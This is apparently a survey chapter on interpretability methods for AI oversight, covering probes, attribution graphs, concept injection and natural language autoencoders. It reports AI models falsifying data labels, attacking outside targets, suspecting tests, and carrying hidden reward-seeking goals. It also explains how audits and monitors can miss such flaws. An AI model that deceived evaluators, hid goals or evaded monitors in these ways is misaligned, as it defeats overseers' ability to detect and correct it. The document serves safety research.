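If unfaithfulness had a single internal signature, a detector trained in one setting should work in others. CIE-Scorer kept 91% of its usual F1 when it moved from general knowledge to logic, but less than half in most transfers involving maths. VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy across the subjects of FaithCoT-Bench, but these percentages understate the loss because guessing already scores 0.5. For example, a detector that keeps 89% of a 0.72 score falls to 0.64 and loses over a third of its advantage over chance.

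A VERITAS classifier trained on Llama and applied directly to Qwen kept 81% to 89% of its performance, depending on how finely the researchers divided the layers. Its balanced accuracy on Qwen was roughly 0.56 to 0.60.

Angdembay and colleagues found even less transfer within a single benchmark. A linear probe could detect unfaithful chains among wrong answers in Llama (AUROC 0.67) and among right answers in Qwen (0.70). Neither model had a probe that worked on both, and the transfer scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. The samples were small, but the results suggest that muddled reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and a made-up justification for a right one may differ internally, in which case unfaithfulness may have no single signature.

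### What tracing adds to a simple probe

Tracing takes a lot of computation. For CRV, Zhao and colleagues used 32 H200 chips to train a transcoder with 131,072 features for each MLP block in Llama, and every reasoning step then needs its own graph. They describe the method as a scientific instrument that is too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier. CIE-Scorer's token selection cuts peak memory by about half compared with CRV, and running time by 47% to 68% on the two datasets where CRV could run, but it still needs transcoders and a graph for every sentence. A linear probe needs only the activations from a forward pass, and Angdembay and colleagues ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards.

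Tracing detected errors far better than the probes that Zhao and colleagues tested, but those probes may have been unusually weak. On two of the three tasks, the linear probe worked best at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet computed anything.

There is little evidence that tracing is worth the effort for detecting unfaithfulness. The baselines for CIE-Scorer don't include a linear probe. VERITAS, which doesn't use attribution graphs, had better balanced accuracy than simple probes, but on BonaFide with Qwen3 one of the probes had a higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.88). The language-model judges that VERITAS outperformed were also small. With Qwen3, VERITAS's AUROC averages about 0.77 across the four FaithCoT-Bench subjects, roughly what Angdembay and colleagues got by asking GPT-4o-mini to read the text. The two tests differ in detail, but the comparison doesn't suggest much benefit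 from using the model's internals.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) provides stronger evidence that internal data can help. It trained probes to detect chains that rationalise a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. The probes did about as well before the model had written any reasoning as a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the whole chain, and they did better than the monitor at the end of the chain. Angdembay and colleagues also found that their probe's scores and the GPT-4o-mini judge's were almost unrelated on Llama's wrong answers. Combining the two worked modestly better than using the judge alone, so the probe detected something the judge missed.

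When a probe flags a chain, its score doesn't show the auditor which sentence is false or what the model did instead. An attribution graph can suggest an explanation, such as "the model worked backwards from the user's 4", which the auditor can test by intervention. It might therefore make sense to screen large numbers of chains with probes and trace only the few they flag. None of these studies tested that combination, and it could catch only the kinds of unfaithfulness that the probe had learned to recognise.

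## Self-reports and machine-written descriptions of internal states

A probe gives an auditor a score, and an attribution graph gives a diagram that takes an hour or more to understand. An accurate, plain-language description of a model's internal state would be much easier to use. Researchers have tried to get one by asking the model and by training a second model to read its activations and describe them.

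Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1 gives some reason to doubt models' self-reports, but it is only one case. A better test is to change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes to match.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a technique called concept injection. For a word such as "bread", it works as follows:

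1. Record the model's activations at one layer, just before it replies to "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. The result, $v$, is a direction that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and replies, replace each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

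A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for it, and then named the right concept. A model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one trial, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model first denied that anything was unusual, then used the word out of context, and only then changed its answer to yes.

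Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported an injected thought. A report of an injected thought is therefore good evidence that there was one, but a denial is weak evidence that there wasn't. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought but continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

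The main attraction of concept injection is that the experimenter controls the state being reported. A model trained to take risks may describe itself as a risk-taker, but the training could have produced the behaviour and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Concept injection was the only experiment they knew of that effectively ruled it out.

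Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the "bread" direction into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. So its account of an earlier output depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The claim that it had intended the word was still wrong, because the model hadn't chosen it.

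*Latent Introspection* (2026) found something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through stored results from earlier tokens. By default, the injection made almost no difference. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such results, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The prompt can evidently have a large effect on whether a model reports an earlier state.

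### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
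| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to an injected "bread", one would expect near misses such as "toast", but the wrong guesses had no such connection to the injected concept. Even the right guesses may not come from the model inspecting its internal state. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to write about it, and Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection stopped before its reply began. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* applied Lindsey's stricter standard to one of the same models and found no successes.

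*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects to yes-or-no questions in general because an injection may just make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey had checked for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked questions closer to the original. Under injection, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. In 16% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below the detection rate at the same layer and strength, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the effect there. At many other layers, Qwen reported injections into another model as often as injections into itself.

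*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Different concepts activate different features in the layers just after the injection. These features suppress later "gate" features that otherwise promote the answer "No", much as familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features in Haiku. Detecting the injection and naming the concept use largely separate mechanisms, with naming handled in later layers, which fits the finding that models can do one without the other.

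The same work suggests that training can hide the ability. Before training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The assistant version gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at a low strength. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Assistants often learn to deny having thoughts, which may account for many of the missed injections.

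In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that an injection is also an unusual event. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish the two when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt.

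Singh and colleagues also require that a model have a representation of its own state, not just that its reports be accurate. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector was unusually long would detect many injections, but it wouldn't contain anything we would call such a representation. They don't claim that models lack these representations, only that these experiments don't show them. Lindsey likewise says his results don't demonstrate them directly.

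Even an accurate report that "something is unusual" doesn't explain a model's answer. This is a more practical problem than whether the report counts as introspection, which an overseer may not care about. To explain why it answered "Houston", a model would need to identify which internal state mattered and what that state did. Concept injection gives only weak evidence that models can do the first and none that they can do the second.

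### Training models to describe their own features

If models are poor at describing their internals, training might make them better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce correct answers, then trained models to give those answers in words. They covered three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B:

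- what kinds of text activate a given feature;
- how the output would change if someone replaced an activation with one from another prompt; and
- how the answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B".

Planted-hint experiments test the last of these. Li and colleagues found that a model trained to explain its own computations generally explained them better than a different model trained to do so.

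For feature descriptions, they inserted the feature's direction into the explaining model as if it were a word. The table shows how well the descriptions matched existing labels for features left out of training. The last column is for whole activations rather than single features, and measures how well a description predicts where the same direction will be active in other texts. Higher scores are better on both measures.

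| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with labels | Prediction from whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped with feature labels. Li and colleagues attribute part of the result to privileged access, a model's ability to use information about itself that an outsider lacks. But the model's close relatives did about as well as the model itself, so the advantage may come mostly from compatible activation formats. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama also suggest this. Its vectors have a different length, so it needs a learned conversion to read the smaller model's activations. Training that conversion beforehand raised its label score from 63.9 to 74.1 and its score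 on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

A model trained this way could learn the mistakes in its labels, such as "references to coffee" for a feature that also responds to "coffin". But the trained descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well as the labels did, and sometimes slightly better.

Evidence for privileged access in other tasks is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgments tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations also appeared in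 the Gemma 3 family, which writes no separate reasoning before it answers, so the advantage there can't come from rereading a reasoning trace.

### How people explain their own choices

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised this problem about humans, arguing that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In the experiments they cited, participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson thought people construct such reasons from the situation and from general beliefs about how decisions are made. Similarly, Haiku may have described carrying the 1 because people usually explain addition that way.

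*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, discusses an experiment in which researchers asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked for reasons. Many participants didn't notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Opus 4.1 did something similar when it accepted "bread" as a word it had meant to write.

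The comparison doesn't imply that every self-report is invented. Šekrst and Geld also cite Smith and Miller's objection that Nisbett and Wilson compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, a comparison that can't establish what any one person had access to. In a later study of the swapped choices, participants based their reports on both misleading feedback and internal evidence about their decision, and relied more on the feedback when that evidence was weak. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting information one attended to during a task from explaining why one made a decision, which requires further inference. By that distinction, it would be unsurprising if a model could report that it had represented Texas but not how it used Texas to reach Austin.

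A model's report can change without a change in the process it seems to describe. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss an experiment on J-space, the set of directions that make particular words more likely. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", but it continued the passage in Spanish. Its report evidently relied on a representation that it did not need for routine writing.

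J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. It normally leaves out routine information, such as the number of characters in the current line, unless a task explicitly requires it. If models can report only what is in this space, even an honest and well-trained model's description of itself will omit some computations.

### Training a separate reader

Researchers can ask a model about its internal states, or they can train another model to read the first model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. It learns from examples where researchers know the answer, for instance because they wrote the hidden instructions that the first model was following.

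Activation oracles are convenient when an auditor knows what to ask, but a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian might answer "yes" just because that answer is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When they asked one about a refusal concerning electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

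A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions or known answers. It consists of two models adapted from the one under study:

- **The verbalizer** is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one of the word vectors in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
- **The reconstructor** is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear transformation converts its last activation into an estimate of the original.

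If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate, training makes the average squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\text{AV}(h)$ is the distribution from which the verbalizer samples its text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the correct vector is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward $-\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$. For open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like the ones that gave better reconstructions.

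This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from its initial style. The English therefore comes from one model's guesses about what another is doing, and the researchers acknowledge that this builds in unknown biases.

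They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

High scores could come from a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

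Training for a day and a half on 16 H100 chips raised the score for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so the method is impractical to apply to every token of a very long transcript.

### Changing the description to change the model

Because an NLA can turn text back into an activation, researchers can edit a description and test whether the model behaves accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time using Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit well before the model wrote the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the original activation:

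$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". This is decent evidence that the state at the line break influences the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely wherever it could fit.

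Another edit avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the machine-written descriptions of the model's internal state at the end of the formula so that even numbers were penalised. Adding the resulting difference to the activation there made the model choose odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention any particular odd number, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose its number.

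Both results come from artificial prompts, and the one about rewards was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Descriptions can also be useful without an edit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt entirely in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions and this test led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The evidence for the cause came from the data itself, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

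### False details and more reliable themes

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description cited a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims like this and check them against the text. They found that:

- claims about themes, such as "Korean historical records", were true more often than claims about names or quotations;
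- claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true; and
- deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this was too noisy for checking individual claims.

They therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated claims. This seems sensible, but repetition isn't independent confirmation, because activations at neighbouring tokens have a lot in common and the verbalizer could easily make the same mistake about all of them.

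Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

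The same descriptions were surprisingly informative. A language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even a wrong name can indicate that the text concerns somebody's real name and that the name ends in something like "-zell". The reconstructor needs such clues, but training doesn't require them to be true statements.

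Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A modified training objective limited that increase while keeping most of the gain in usefulness, so the problem may be partly fixable.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Auditors are more interested in claims about what the model is doing, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

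### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers test models for harmful behaviour before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. The question is whether NLAs can detect a suspicion the model doesn't mention.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't resort to blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

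No one can observe directly whether the model believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three changes that should raise or lower any such belief, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with conversations from real use.
- **Steering.** They took the difference between activations for a prompt that mentioned testing and for a similar one that didn't, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. Descriptions mentioned evaluation more often after addition and less often after subtraction, in all six evaluations they tried this on.
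- **Realism.** They rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests. A chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across 11 evaluations, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to evaluation in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

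These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. A transcript counts if the description of even one of 50 tokens mentions evaluation, so rare mentions can flag many transcripts. If descriptions mentioned evaluation by mistake one time in a thousand, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts, because $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. The percentages become meaningful when compared with those for real conversations, and the researchers recommend using them only to compare one setting with another.

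The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first names words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says the state's purpose is to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that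 the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction away from the right vector.

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Training rewards a description for letting the reconstructor recover the activation.
2. A description can do that by identifying the activation, whether or not its account of the activation's role is true.
3. So a high reconstruction score doesn't show that this account is true.

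This seems right, and Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a person reading the descriptions would think that rewarded behaviour was penalised, and vice versa. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, but the reconstruction score can't detect it.

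Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For about 95 conversations on each of two open models, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. A judge then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched ranking with a mismatched description and 100% was perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When given the conversation itself instead of the description, it scored 92% to 100%. When the alternatives were accounts of different conversations, methods based on the Qwen NLA scored 58% to 74%. The descriptions helped identify which conversation an activation came from, but were much less useful for checking the details of an account.

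The same paper gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, and also ran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is perhaps the most discouraging result for checking explanations with NLAs, because such a check should find unacknowledged hints. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, and NLAs for larger models might do better.

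The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that the reconstruction score is not the only evidence for the descriptions. When the researchers edited "rewarded" to "penalised", Opus 4.6 chose odd numbers more often. That would be hard to explain if the words had their meanings swapped, or if the state had nothing to do with the choice. Sparse-autoencoder features also generally supported the descriptions, and an attribution graph supported the account of why Opus had reported 491 instead of the tool's result.

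Šekrst and Geld accept these checks, but point out that the evidence then comes from the interventions and the other methods, not from the reconstruction. This evidence also supports only the claims that someone has tested. Agreement with features is fairly weak support, since features tend to represent broad concepts and the descriptions are often more specific. An "evaluation" feature and an NLA description could both indicate that a state concerns evaluation without showing what the model does with it.

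Even a successful intervention can have more than one explanation. The edit to the reward might have produced more odd answers by changing a belief about what the system prompt rewards, or by acting like a new instruction to avoid even numbers.

The evidence that models suspect they are being tested has a similar gap. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing only the artificial style of the prompt would also be stronger in tests than in real use, and weaker after a realistic rewrite. Steering addresses this objection slightly better than these comparisons do, because the added direction came from a prompt that mentioned testing. But if researchers add a "testing" direction and the descriptions then mention tests, this mainly shows that the NLA can read that direction. It doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested in the unsteered transcripts.

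One could try to separate the model's belief that it is being tested from the style of the prompt by using prompts whose style is misleading, such as a student's real request for help that includes a copied exam question, and a casual message that is actually a test. If the descriptions followed the exam format rather than the evidence about who was asking, the NLA would be detecting artificial prompts, not suspicion.

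For descriptions in general, Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the words that identify a state from the claims about its role. An auditor could then edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score does not support the claim. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. This test would take few enough resources to run often, but it needs a claim that predicts some particular behaviour. "The model prefers even numbers because they are rewarded" makes such a prediction, but "the model suspects a test" predicts nothing definite until someone knows how the model would behave if it didn't suspect one.

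## What evidence would justify relying on interpretability for oversight

How much evidence an overseer needs depends on what happens if the method is wrong. If an engineer checks the wrong batch of training data because of a machine-written description, they waste an afternoon. If a developer treats the same kind of description as proof that a model has no hidden aims, the developer may release a dangerous model.

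### Four uses with rising demands

Developers and auditors can use attribution graphs, feature labels and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to form hypotheses about a model, audit it before release, monitor it in use, or support a claim that it is safe. The table lists what they would need to know for each purpose.

| What they need to know | Suggesting hypotheses | Auditing before release | Monitoring in use | Supporting a safety claim |
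|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal support from interventions | Can come afterwards | For each reported flaw | For the signal the monitor uses | For each internal mechanism the argument cites |
| Miss rate | Unimportant | Needed to interpret a clean result | Needed for each kind of misbehaviour | Must be low |
| False-alarm rate | Low enough to save time | Can be moderate if people check each alarm | Must be very low | Can be moderate if people check each alarm |
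| Stability | Unimportant | On unfamiliar inputs | On users' inputs and after every update | On both, even if the model tries to evade the check |
| Independence from the model's own account | Useful | Needed if the model might conceal something | Needed if the model might conceal something | Essential |
| Gain over cheaper methods | Saves time | Finds flaws that other tests miss | Catches cases that text monitors miss | Rules out something that other evidence leaves open |

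Independence is hard to judge. Neither an attribution graph nor an NLA uses the model's explanation, but the NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. If that model had learned to conceal a goal, the copy might conceal it too. Training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help reconstruct the activation. This should discourage it from leaving things out, though that expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

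### Suggesting hypotheses

Using internal evidence to suggest hypotheses is already justified, because the hypotheses are then tested against other evidence. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's descriptions referred to the new language well before the model wrote in it. They also suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. NLA descriptions often contain false details, but this no longer mattered once the researchers found the faulty training data.

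The best measure of success for this use is how much time the method saves. An engineer who searched the training data for prompts and replies in different languages would have found the fault without an NLA. But the engineer would first have to think of that search, and a description that keeps mentioning Russian makes that much easier.

### What a clean audit is worth

An auditor looks for flaws that nobody has described yet, and will often find none. The value of that result depends on how many flaws the method misses.

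Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem, and a check with no false alarms catches 25% of them. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem. The check finds 25 of these and passes the other 975 models, 75 of which still have it. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 75/975, or 7.7%. If $p$ is the share of models with a problem and $s$ is the share of those that the check catches, then

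$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If the check catches 95% of the problems, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The two audit reports could be identical, so a reader can't interpret a clean result without knowing the miss rate.

These figures are invented, and the real catch rate of attribution graphs is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded with about a quarter of their prompts, which gives no reason to assume a high catch rate, though that fraction isn't itself a catch rate.

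To estimate the share $s$ of flaws that a check catches, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. The chance that the check catches $n$ independent flaws in a row is $s^n$. For $s = 0.95$, this first falls below 5% at $n = 59$, where $0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$. So a check would have to catch 59 known flaws without a miss before researchers could conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that it catches more than 95% of flaws. That conclusion would apply only to flaws like those in the test, and flaws that researchers plant on purpose may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident.

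### A model with a known hidden goal

The best-studied test case is a model organism that names chocolate as the best soup ingredient because it has learned to give answers that reward models score highly. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature related to the reward models' biases was active in all 100 dialogues. Suppressing such features cut one biased behaviour from about 48% of cases to 12%.

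This is good causal evidence. The features accounted for roughly three quarters of the behaviour, and the rest presumably came through parts of the model that the researchers didn't suppress. But the researchers knew about the goal before they looked for it, so the result doesn't show that they would have found it otherwise. A feature that is active in every dialogue would also be useless as a monitor, because an overseer couldn't use it to identify which answers the goal affected. It might work as an audit signal, provided it is rarely active in models without the goal.

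A blind audit is a harder test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the root cause of misbehaviour in the same kind of model, which Marks and colleagues had built for earlier work on auditing. Agents with NLAs did this more effectively than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without access to the training data that had caused the flaw.

If particular documents caused a flaw, an auditor who can search the training data has an easier way to find it than using NLAs, and developers can usually search their own data. NLAs would be most valuable where a flaw has no obvious source in the data, for example because it arose during reinforcement learning. They would also help an outside auditor without access to the data, but only if the developer shared the model's activations.

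The audit still concerns one flaw in one model, so running the agents many times shows how reliably they find that flaw but gives little evidence of how many other flaws they would miss.

### Audits of Claude models before release

Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits of its models. For Opus 4.6, they helped explain the language switching and the unreported tool result, and they produced descriptions that mentioned being tested when the model's own text didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers observed reasoning about grading in training transcripts where the model hadn't written any.

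These findings show that NLAs can contribute to real audits under time pressure, but they are all positive results. Nobody knows what the audits missed, so the findings don't help us interpret the parts of the audits that found nothing.

Behavioural tests are becoming harder to interpret, which makes a strong case for adding internal evidence to audits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests of a model released in September, includes an evaluation by Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were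 not substantial evidence either way.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran into a similar problem when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this suspicion influenced Astra's actions.

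The model's text already contains the suspicion here, but its causal role is unknown. An auditor could suppress the internal representation of "this is a simulation" and see whether the attacks became rarer. If they did, Astra would be less dangerous in reality than the test suggests. The auditor would first have to show that the representation concerns simulation and not just the style of the prompt, a difficulty that also affects NLA measurements of suspicion.

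An audit applies only to the version of the model that the auditor examined. Further training can change what a feature responds to, or create mechanisms that did not exist when the transcoder was trained. If a developer kept training a model until it stopped triggering a check, the flaw might be gone or might only have become undetectable to that check. The developer would need a second check that was not used in the training to tell which had happened.

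### Monitoring in use

A monitor examines far more cases than an audit, and nearly all of them are harmless, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of these but flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 10 million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

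A slower second check could examine only the flagged conversations. If it kept 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 72 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review by hand. Tracing might suit this role, since it is far too slow to run on every conversation. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both tended to wrongly flag the same conversations, many more false alarms would remain.

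Internal monitors have to compete with monitors that read text, which are cheaper and already in use. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work with a system that sees the model's chain of thought, its actions and the results. To find out what each source contributes, the company tested monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. It summarised their performance with a measure that depends on two rates:

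$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0, and so does a monitor that flags nothing.

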